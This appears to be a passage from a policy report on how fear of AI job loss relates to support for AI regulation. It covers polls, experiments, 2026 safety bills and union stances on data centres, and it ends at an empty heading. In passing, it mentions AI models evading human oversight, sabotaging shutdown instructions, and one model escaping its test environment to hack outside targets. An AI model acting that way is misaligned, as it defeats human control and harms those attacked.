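The coefficient b is the effect of pocketbook concern (worry about one's own job), and c is the effect of sociotropic concern (worry about other people's jobs). The two usually go together, so leaving one out distorts the estimate for the other. Suppose b is 0.1, c is 0.4, and each extra point of pocketbook concern comes with half a point more sociotropic concern. A researcher who asked only about respondents' own jobs would then estimate b as 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, three times its true value. The OECD found a 13-point gap in support for robot taxes between fearful workers and others, which could overstate the effect of pocketbook concern for the same reason.

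In *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans set out to examine how support for AI regulation relates to people's exposure to AI at work and their concern about its effects on the national economy, the labour market and democracy. They use surveys designed for the purpose in Britain and the United States, which they chose because Britain has a stronger tradition of government intervention in the economy. The study addresses the right question, but its conference abstract reports no results.

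An Australian study gives better evidence on sociotropic expectations but did not measure pocketbook concern. In *Policy interventions for the future of work*, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) analysed a survey of 1,035 adults from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents rated how likely it was that "some jobs" would go to robots, software, AI or people on digital platforms within five years. More than three-quarters thought that technology would replace some jobs, but someone could easily agree with that without being worried at all.

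On five-point scales, each extra point of expected job loss among other Australians was associated with 0.22 points more support for a tax on robots or technology companies and 0.23 points more support for education and training. Support for a basic income also rose, but support for limits on working hours did not rise significantly. People who expected other Australians to lose their jobs thus wanted adoption limits, compensation and training, and showed no sign of preferring one to another.

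Some of these links could arise because some people agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. Churchill and colleagues also asked about optimistic expectations, such as safer and less boring work, so this can be checked. People with these expectations were also more supportive of training, by the same 0.23 points, so the link between expected displacement and support for training may only reflect a tendency to agree. But they were no more supportive of the robot tax, which makes it more likely that people connect the tax with job losses in particular.

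Pocketbook and sociotropic concerns can overlap. A payroll clerk who expects AI to ruin payroll work everywhere is worried about colleagues, the occupation and next year's salary, and may not be able to tell a pollster which matters most. Jacobs looked at workers who expected AI to harm employment and job quality in their own industry. Among those who valued their work mainly for its purpose, its company or its status, this expectation was associated with an especially steep rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the political system is "rigged", though such discontent is not the same as support for AI regulation.

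## Does support for protecting jobs extend to safety rules for powerful AI?

Many people want the government both to protect jobs and to keep powerful AI under control, but it is much less clear that fear for their own jobs makes them want safety regulation. A payroll clerk might support a robot tax because she expects to be laid off, and support incident reporting because she read about an AI system that broke into another company's computers. A wave of layoffs should increase support for safety regulation if fear of job loss causes that support, but it may not if the same people just happen to hold both views.

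### How far the two kinds of support overlap

In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press runs the center with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

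These totals guarantee a large overlap. If exactly 80% of adults rated each goal highly, only 20% did not in each case, so at least 60% must have rated both highly. But the totals do not show that the two answers are related. Even if they were unrelated, 64% would have rated both highly (0.8 × 0.8), and people who cared about protecting workers would be no more likely than others to care about human control.

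Only about half of respondents called promoting innovation important, and slightly fewer said this about competing with China, so they were not simply calling everything important. But "human control" is vague. A clerk might take it to mean a manager checking an algorithm's decision to dismiss someone, which is a workplace AI rule.

The totals also do not show who fears for their own job. Labow compares Democrats with Republicans but does not compare workers by how secure they feel in their jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, breaks down its results by party, age and AI use.

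Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in Fortune's report, was most concerned about job losses, including his own, but he also brought up the film "Terminator", in which robots kill people. His case shows that a worker can have both worries, but not that one led to the other.

In a May 2026 poll, people who worried more that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on were also more pessimistic about its long-term effects. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 74% of the very worried were pessimistic, compared with 48% of the somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of the unworried. The very worried were 25% of adults and, by these figures, about 36% of pessimists. But these results measure pessimism rather than policy preferences, and YouGov does not report how the groups differed on whether AI was moving too fast.

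Comparing age groups does not settle the question. In YouGov's poll, adults under 30 were more worried than older people about these jobs but less likely to think AI was moving too fast (64%, compared with 79% of those aged 65 and over). But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over.

Some of the strongest demand for regulation comes from people who feel fairly secure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, grouped about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries by their attitudes. In the group most likely to think there was too little AI regulation, 60% held that view. People in this group did not see their own jobs as especially vulnerable. They were generally affluent and worried about wider problems, such as AI in warfare.

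### How safety measures would affect a threatened job

Some safety measures could do more than others to help workers keep their jobs. Three bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 show what incident reporting, testing and shutdown powers could look like.

Incident reporting would do almost nothing to protect a payroll clerk's job. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous events, including a model trying to evade human oversight or someone stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. California already requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the statute as published by CounselStack, a legal database. Moran's list of events doesn't include job losses. It does include a model's ability to automate AI research, and a report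 of that could be an early warning of faster displacement. But the bill exempts reports from public disclosure, so the clerk would probably never see it.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors to check whether the developers had done enough to reduce catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Lost wages are not property damage, so a model that could do all of the country's payroll work might pass easily. Testing might delay a new model a little, but it could also speed up displacement if cautious employers were more willing to buy a model that had passed.

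The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most expensive models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a loss of control, a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

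Eliminating 2,000 payroll jobs that pay $50,000 a year would also cost workers $100 million a year, but it would not count as an incident, because an employer who buys payroll software intends it to do payroll. Even an actual shutdown might not bring the jobs back. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider measures such as moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, so a hospital would probably run payroll on an older model before rehiring its clerks.

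A pause in development could matter more. Suppose a clerk has a 20% chance of losing her job to AI within two years, and that this risk builds up evenly over time. A delay to new models then lowers her risk as follows:

fall in risk = 20% × share of risk from unreleased models × (length of delay ÷ two years)

| Measure | Delay to new models | Fall in risk if all of it comes from unreleased models | Fall in risk if half of it does |
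|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | None | 0 points | 0 points |
| Pre-release testing | Two weeks | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Emergency suspension | 45 days | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| General pause | Six months | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

The delays are illustrative, except for the 45 days, which is the limit for a provisional suspension under the FRONTIER Act. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the government could renew it. The suspension figure is probably too high, because an order would apply to one developer and the clerk's employer could buy a rival's model.

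At best, a six-month pause would be worth as much to the clerk as an adoption limit that cut her risk from 20% to 15%. But the pause would only postpone the danger, which may be enough for someone who retires in two years but not for a 25-year-old. A pause in development also wouldn't stop employers from adopting existing models.

### Who wanted to slow or ban AI in 2023

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Average support for slowing AI development was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, based on combined questions about campaigns and government regulation. Support averaged 4.7 on the same scale for a set of bans covering AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient machines.

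Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans, after adjustment for trust and demographics. The risk measure averaged answers to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

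None of these statements mentions work. A clerk who expects a layoff could agree that AI may harm her personally, so the measure probably captures some fear of job loss along with fear of extinction. The data are public, so researchers could check whether answers to the question about personal harm predict support on their own. A general dislike of AI could also explain both those answers and the support.

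People who trusted AI technologies were less supportive of both policies, and those who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown. The main measure of trust in government predicted more support only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in companies and in AI. Without that adjustment, it had almost no correlation with support for either policy, because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies.

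The demographic results give little sign that fear of losing a job explains support for the two policies. Education made no difference to support, although graduates tend to have more exposed jobs. Older adults were more supportive of both policies, even though many of them have retired. But the analysis did not include job worry or occupation, so it cannot rule out job fear as a reason for support. The 2026 polls do not resolve this either. They show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but people can think so without wanting a law to slow it down.

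### Job messages and catastrophe messages

Campaigners have tried to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 18 short messages on six themes to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction, scored lowest.

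This is good evidence about which messages people find compelling, but it does not show how messages about jobs affect support for safety regulation. Everyone could see messages on every theme, so no group read only about jobs before answering questions about testing or a pause. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children. Few of them were likely to fear for their own jobs, so sociotropic concern probably explains much of the appeal. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

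*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the polling firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals rated a script as they heard it. The script began with current problems, such as job losses and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophic risks. It then proposed rules such as government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch". In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

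That finding is encouraging for supporters of safety regulation, but it does not show that fear about jobs increased support. Engagious did not randomly assign some groups to a script without the part about jobs. The participants might have supported testing and a kill switch anyway, because both sound like sensible precautions.

In the first round, warnings from AI executives did not persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. For the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants then found the danger much more believable. The script had changed in other ways too, but the result suggests that people need evidence of the danger itself, and that worrying about jobs does little to convince them of it.

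It may also be hard to raise fears about losing jobs with a message. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in either 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away. The experiment varied only the timing of the threat and did not test a message about catastrophe.

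None of these studies randomly assigned people to a job message or a catastrophe message and compared their support for a particular safety rule. The studies therefore cannot show whether fear of job loss causes support for safety regulation.

### How job fear could lead to support for safety

One plausible link is distrust of AI companies. In a May 2026 poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% of American adults thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were doing so to gain more power for themselves. Someone who thinks a company would sacrifice her job for profit may also doubt that it would admit to building a dangerous model. She would then have a reason to support audits and incident reporting, even though neither protects her job.

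But the distrust may have another source, such as experience with social media. It can also extend to the government. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. Some liberals in the Engagious groups worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. A clerk who trusts neither her employer nor the government may see little point in safety regulation.

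A wish to delay automation would raise support for a pause but not for incident reporting. A legislator who needs votes for a pause may not mind why people want one. But these supporters could lose interest once the pause ended, or turn against a testing system that approved a model able to do their jobs.

Seeing how capable AI is may also lead workers to think it is dangerous. A clerk who watches a model finish a week's work in a minute might conclude that a more advanced one could do serious harm. There is little evidence for this. In the 2023 British experiment, using ChatGPT made people less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity, though watching an AI agent take over most of one's job could have a different effect.

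A better experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly show people a story about layoffs in their own occupation, a story about AI escaping human control, or neither, and then ask about a pause and an incident-reporting rule. If the layoff story raised support only for the pause, a wish for delay would be the likely reason. If it raised support for both, distrust or a sense of AI's power would be more plausible. The registered experiment *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, run in June 2026, randomly assigned videos and measured both job expectations and support for AI regulation. However, it combined the regulation questions into a single index, which could hide differences in support between policies.

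### Should campaigns combine jobs and safety?

Campaigners disagree about whether to combine the two causes. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) argue in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* that the AI companies' safety agenda is too narrow, because a system can be fully under human control and still displace workers. They cite a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries from 2024 and 2025, in which a majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Demand for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. These results show that people care about displacement when they judge workplace rules, but they do not show that this concern leads people to want safety regulation.

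A joint campaign risks giving jobs most of the attention. For *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, Change Research asked Americans an open question about AI's future, and job loss and economic displacement were by far the most common theme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether economic disruption or a loss of human control worried them more. A politician could respond with a robot tax, claim to have dealt with AI, and leave dangerous models untested.

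Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns on everyday harms can lead to safety regulation. For example, they say public anger over chatbots that may have contributed to suicides could lead to testing, audits and liability rules, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They admit that governments might stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

The argument that regulating one harm from AI builds the capacity to regulate others is weaker for jobs than for children's safety. An agency that tests chatbots for harm to children needs engineers who can examine models, and those engineers could look for other dangers too, whereas collecting a robot tax mostly requires accountants.

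Conversely, other critics worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does to workers now. Forced-choice questions can exaggerate this conflict. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately, and large majorities rated both highly. But those ratings do not show what happens when legislators have time for only one bill, or whether hearing more about one danger makes people care less about the other.

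Senator Bernie Sanders has combined job protection and AI safety rules in one bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws requiring government safety approval before AI is released, preventing job displacement and sharing AI's wealth with the public. The press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, warns of a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that "destroys the planet".

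People who fear for their jobs and people who fear a catastrophe both have reason to support the bill's pause. But someone who wants only safety testing would have to accept the other conditions, and the pause could last for years if Congress could not agree on how to prevent job displacement. Existing data centres could also keep running the models that employers already use.

The FRONTIER Act would treat safety rules and workplace rules differently, limiting new state rules on catastrophic risk but leaving states free to regulate how employers use AI. The bill has sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan.

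Safety rules and job protection may not need separate bills to win bipartisan support, however. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control and to protecting workers, but they differed more over minimising environmental harm. Sanders's bill also includes conditions on climate change and the environment, so a bill that combined only safety testing and job protection might divide voters less by party than his would.

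## Does the support last when regulation has a cost?

Most polls about AI regulation leave out what it would cost. A payroll clerk can say that employers should not replace staff with AI, and the pollster never asks whether she would accept higher prices or a weaker economy in return. Support for regulation in general stays high when pollsters say that rules might slow AI down, but support for limits on workplace technology weakens when people hear that the limits could harm growth. People also want less strict rules when AI creates jobs as well as replacing them. Few American voters treated AI as a leading issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

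### Slower development as the cost

The cost pollsters mention most often is slower development. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 American adults about AI. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91% called guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The second question was about safety regulation, and mentioning the cost seems to have deterred few people.

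But slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to develop quickly. A clerk who expects AI to take her job would gain from the delay. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow described, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and to them "even if it slows development" may sound like another reason to say yes. The King's College London finding that 66% of the British public wanted AI companies closely regulated even if this slowed development has the same problem.

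Other polls set regulation against economic benefits. Euronews (2025) reports a YouGov survey in seven EU countries, where only 11% to 20% thought it more important for technology such as AI to develop freely than to be regulated effectively. Support for effective regulation was highest in Spain, at 73%, yet half of respondents there also expected AI to be good for Europe's economic growth. People can evidently want AI regulated without thinking it is bad for the economy.

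*UK Compass* reports a survey of 2,774 British adults on six choices between safety and economic opportunity. On four of these, including independent oversight and child safety, supporters of regulation outnumbered opponents by between three and seven to one. On the other two, digital identity and access to health service data, opinion was almost evenly divided. People may find it easier to picture what they would gain from a hospital that can use their records than from "economic opportunity", but this is a guess.

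### Job losses, new jobs and profits

Sacchi and Buzzelli reported a survey of nine European countries, the United States and South Korea that shows how demand for regulation changes with AI's effects on jobs and profits. Support for an independent AI authority ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Such an authority could test dangerous models or supervise employers, so these figures measure support for regulation in general.

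For AI at work, people wanted the strictest rules when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and much less strict ones when AI also created jobs. They seem to object most to job losses that benefit nobody. If they mainly resented companies for getting rich at workers' expense, they should have wanted the strictest rules when firms cut jobs and made more money. Economists use the term "so-so technologies" for those, such as self-checkout machines, that replace workers without making firms much more productive.

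Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than right-leaning ones, but the employment scenario mattered more than ideology. Radical-right voters were as sensitive to AI's effects on jobs as anyone else. Views on workplace AI therefore depend on more than party loyalty. They also may not come from fear of losing one's own job, since people can react to layoffs at firms where they don't work.

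Sacchi and Buzzelli date the survey to spring 2024 in one passage and to 2024 and 2025 in another. Either way, people answered well before September 2026, when a resignation at the AI company Anthropic revived public debate about AI systems escaping human control.

A more recent survey in 37 countries found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In October 2026, a survey of over 7,300 American adults found that people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). If the 11-country results still hold, these expectations should keep demand for workplace regulation high. But that demand could fall quickly if AI turned out to create many jobs.

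### Lower prices

Automation can also make products cheaper, and people care a great deal about that. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, ran experiments with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a firm introducing new computer-based technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages. A second read that the change would bring some job losses, some job gains and possibly lower prices. A third saw four tables with randomly varied figures for prices, wages and the number of high-skilled and low-skilled workers.

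People who read about benefits as well as costs thought the firm's decision was fairer than people who read only about costs did. The vague description improved opinions more than the specific figures did, perhaps because people imagined larger benefits than the tables showed. Of these figures, price had the largest effect. People were much more likely to call automation fair when it cut prices by 20% or 50% than when prices stayed the same. They also reacted to the number of jobs lost or gained, and to wage cuts but not to wage rises.

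All three groups liked retraining best, and the information made no noticeable difference to support for a basic income, a tax on automation or any other policy in the study.

This looks inconsistent with the 11-country survey, where the scenario changed how much regulation people wanted. The results probably differ because Sacchi and Buzzelli tied the rules to the scenario, while Magistro and colleagues asked about national policies after describing a single firm. Cheaper cars from one manufacturer give people little reason to change their minds about a basic income. The experiment also had no group that read nothing about job losses, so it cannot show how those losses affected support.

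Lower prices matter for adoption limits because a limit may prevent them. In the earlier model of a worker's choice, a payroll clerk would give up about 4.5% of income for a rule that lowered her chance of losing her job from 0.20 to 0.15. Suppose the rule also stops AI from making some goods 20% cheaper. Its cost to her, as a share of income, is

cost = 20% × share of her spending that goes on those goods.

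She still gains from the rule if those goods make up less than about 22% of her spending. The lawyer in the same model, who would give up only 0.9% of income for job protection, gains only if the goods make up less than 5% of spending. Insecure workers should therefore keep supporting a limit at prices that would lead secure workers to stop supporting it. Testing this would require comparing how the two groups react to the same price cut.

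### The argument that regulation harms the economy

Opponents of regulation often say that it will hurt the whole economy. Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, tested this argument in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland in March and April 2023, with 3,500 respondents per country. They asked about six policies:

- more power for unions or workers over new technology;
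- obstacles for firms whose new technology reduces pay or jobs;
- higher taxes and more regulation for firms that automate their workers' tasks;
- rules on digital monitoring at work;
- stronger regulation of platform companies such as Uber;
- higher taxes on large online retailers.

The first three are adoption limits or close to them, and the fourth is a workplace AI rule. None is safety regulation.

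A control group saw only the policies. A second group also read about whom each policy would protect, a third read about its possible economic cost, and a fourth read both arguments. For the union policy, for instance, the argument in favor was that it could help threatened workers, such as older and less educated ones, and the argument against was that it could reduce growth and make the country less competitive. For some other policies, the argument against was that they could raise prices or worsen service.

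Respondents generally supported the policies. The argument that regulation protects workers raised support slightly, while the argument that it harms growth lowered it by more. When people read both, the two effects added together, so support fell overall. The pattern was similar in all five countries.

However, the two arguments were not equally strong. The protective argument often concerned a limited group of workers, while the economic one could concern the whole country. Some policies already mentioned jobs or pay, so the protective argument added little new information to them. The experiment is good evidence that a warning about growth can reduce support for adoption limits, but weaker evidence that people care more about growth than about threatened workers in general.

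The results for exposed workers fit the earlier evidence that fear matters more than exposure. Kuo and Gallego found no clear link between support for the policies and objective measures of risk, but partial evidence of a link between support and workers' own concerns. Workers at higher objective risk also didn't respond more strongly to the protective argument. For the tax on automation, that argument mentioned translators, accountants and sales staff. If self-interest were driving support, the argument should have appealed more to a translator than to a nurse. Many translators may not have felt threatened yet, as ChatGPT was only a few months old.

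Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* has since extended this research to data privacy, misinformation, security and discrimination, as well as the replacement of workers. Another project, *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, tests policy preferences among 6,000 people in AI-exposed occupations in the United States, Germany and Italy. Its April 2026 conference summary describes the design but gives no results.

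### Which AI systems people would ban

Job losses often come with other reasons to restrict an AI system. A system that puts people out of work may also discriminate against them or collect their data without consent. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, separated these reasons with a conjoint experiment in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China, using data from 2019. Each of the 932 respondents saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit.

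The algorithms varied at random in seven ways, including the risk of unemployment, the creation of jobs, privacy, discrimination and how easily people could understand the system's decisions. Ehret gives an example of two workplace systems. One raises productivity and leads to more hiring but shares workers' data without their consent. The other asks for consent, but the employer uses the productivity gains to replace the worker. Which system someone would ban depends on whether they put jobs or privacy first.

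Economic and ethical features both strongly affected which system people chose to ban, and the balance between them varied considerably between countries. Ehret describes the most severe level of unemployment risk as applying to "the respondent and others like the respondent", so it combined concern about one's own job with concern about other people's jobs.

Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, even if they were happy with both, so the experiment shows which systems they disliked more, not whether they wanted any ban. The samples were also small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and came from opt-in online panels. The Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and male.

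In Lundgren and Tallberg's larger experiment in December 2025, people preferred safety to innovation about as strongly for policing and warfare as for the workplace, which also suggests that concern about jobs explains only part of the support for regulation.

### How question wording affects support

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with almost any statement, can inflate support for regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. In agree-or-disagree questions, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 82% wanted companies to prove they could control smarter-than-human AI before building it. Agreement bias alone cannot explain such large majorities. Even if 15% of respondents would have agreed with anything, about 84% of the others, (86 − 15) ÷ 85, would still support the off switch.

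The bias matters more for comparisons between fearful workers and others. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people agree with everything. Of the other 900, 30% (270 people) say they fear for their jobs and 70% want AI regulated, with no connection between the two answers. Then 370 people say they are afraid, and 289 of them want regulation (the 100 who always agree and 189 of the others). That is 78%, compared with 70% of people who are not afraid. The poll would show a gap of eight percentage points even though fear had no effect on support.

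Making people choose between two statements avoids this bias, but the pollster can still make one statement more attractive. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine* describes a poll in which 55% of respondents thought that technology companies should not make "unlimited profits" from AI and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates. Just over half that share preferred the statement that companies should profit as much as the free market allows. The first statement combines two policies, and someone who dislikes unlimited profits may not want companies to pay for every lost job.

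*Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports a poll by The Center Square, an American news service, that asked about beliefs and policies together. Of registered voters, 33% thought that AI threatened humanity and needed federal regulation. Another 31% also wanted regulation, but thought AI would eliminate many jobs without threatening humanity. A further 13% preferred helping people who lost their jobs over regulating the industry.

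The headline figure of 64% for regulation combines the first two groups. A voter who worries about both jobs and humanity fits only the first group, and one who wants regulation to protect privacy fits neither. The even split between the two groups is therefore weak evidence about how many people want regulation because of jobs.

Sponsors and campaign groups can also choose or present results in ways that suit their cause. Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, highlights in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) a finding that 97% of Americans want rules for AI safety and security. It also writes that voters in both parties support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI", but people who want some rules may not want strict ones, let alone a ban.

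### AI as a voting issue

A voter may support regulation, and even accept its costs, without choosing a candidate because of it. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that only 1% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% ranked it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living.

By these figures, most workers who fear for their jobs do not put AI first or second. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 27% of American workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete. About six in ten American adults work, so these workers are roughly 16% of adults. Even if they were the only people who chose AI in the Echelon poll, about three-quarters of them would have chosen other issues. However, 23% of voters named "jobs and the economy" first or second, and a clerk who fears displacement could easily have chosen that instead of AI.

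AI seems more important when people can name several issues. EconoTimes reports that in an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 35% considered AI one of the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. The share is higher still when the question is only about AI. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The answers don't show whether voters would give up anything else for such a plan, or whether they wanted regulation, job protection or both.

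When voters could name any issue in July, they still most wanted congressional candidates to talk about economic issues, and many mentioned prices, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026). In an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

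Data centres attracted more attention than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, voters who opposed them favoured Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race (CBS News, 2026).

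However, most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Opponents may also have been thinking of electricity bills or noise. A vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote for job protection, and it is even weaker evidence of support for safety regulation.

There seem to be no published midterm results comparing exposed workers with less exposed ones. Such a comparison would need data on people's detailed occupations and their fear for their own jobs, and it would need to adjust for party, since Democrats and Republicans already differ on many issues. Without one, we cannot tell whether exposed workers, such as payroll clerks and programmers, were overrepresented among the 35% who called AI important to their vote.

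AI may rank low partly because of what parties offer. Magistro and colleagues note that parties have not consistently mobilised voters against technological change and have more often blamed trade and immigration for lost jobs. Workers cannot easily vote for limits on AI adoption if no candidate proposes them. Fear of AI could start to affect votes once parties take clearly different positions on it, as with the AfD and green policies in Germany.

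## Which workers could lose work through AI regulation?

AI regulation threatens jobs most directly at data centres, which attracted more attention than AI itself in the 2026 midterms. An electrician who spends half the year wiring data centres would lose that work if the government stopped their construction. A rule that slows AI development could lower the pay of programmers at AI companies, but it could also delay the systems that might replace them. In the earlier model of a worker's choice, people resist a rule that raises their own risk, even if they feel safe today.

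### The data-centre moratorium

The moratorium bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 covers data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Congress could end the moratorium only by passing an AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

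Leaders of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected a moratorium on data center construction at the time of its June convention. Chrissy Lynch, head of its Massachusetts branch, argued in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* that "we can build data centers responsibly". Its president, Liz Shuler, told Semafor's Eleanor Mueller that she would not support a moratorium. Delegates passed a resolution demanding that union workers build the sites and that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

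Some unions outside construction were more open to a pause. About six union leaders stood with Sanders when he called for the moratorium in April, but Bloomberg Law reports that only the leaders of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly backed a slowdown. Of those two unions, only the nurses' union formally endorsed the bill. The professors' union, the AAUP, also endorsed it. The American Federation of Teachers, with which the AAUP is affiliated, did not, and its president said it was deferring to the AFL-CIO. Teachers would not lose construction work either, so loyalty to other unions seems to affect a union's position, as well as its own members' jobs.

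### What the building unions want

The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which has about 900,000 members, asks its members to lobby Congress against bans on data centres and for strong labour standards. They have a lot at stake because electrical subcontractors receive 45% to 70% of the construction cost of a typical data centre, according to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026). The plumbers' and pipefitters' union (UA) took the same side in July, after Representative Frank Pallone announced his support for a nationwide moratorium on data centres. In UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026), the union says its president, Mark McManus, will keep fighting to protect the work.

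These unions do not oppose every rule. North America's Building Trades Unions, their umbrella organisation, praised a Senate bill that would set what it called "common-sense" labour standards for data centres (NABTU, 2026). Its president also welcomed an August order by Pennsylvania's governor that covers environmental safeguards and energy costs, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026).

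Plautz (2026) reports in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* that unions in Maine backed a bill to study possible restrictions on data centres, but withdrew their support when legislators added a temporary ban. The ban is probably why they withdrew, since they had accepted the rest of the bill.

Unions have also resisted milder rules. In Colorado, the sponsor of a bill with clean energy requirements added tax incentives to win labour's support, but a coalition of unions still opposed it. The coalition's director argued that the bill could push construction into Wyoming. If developers can easily move, local electricians may lose as much work from an expensive rule in one state as they would from a ban.

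McManus also told Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, that if his union refused to build data centres, "the data centers would still be getting built". This is a reasonable defence of working on them, as only about a third of data-centre construction probably uses union labour, but it is a poor argument against a moratorium, which would also bind non-union builders.

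### How many jobs depend on data centres

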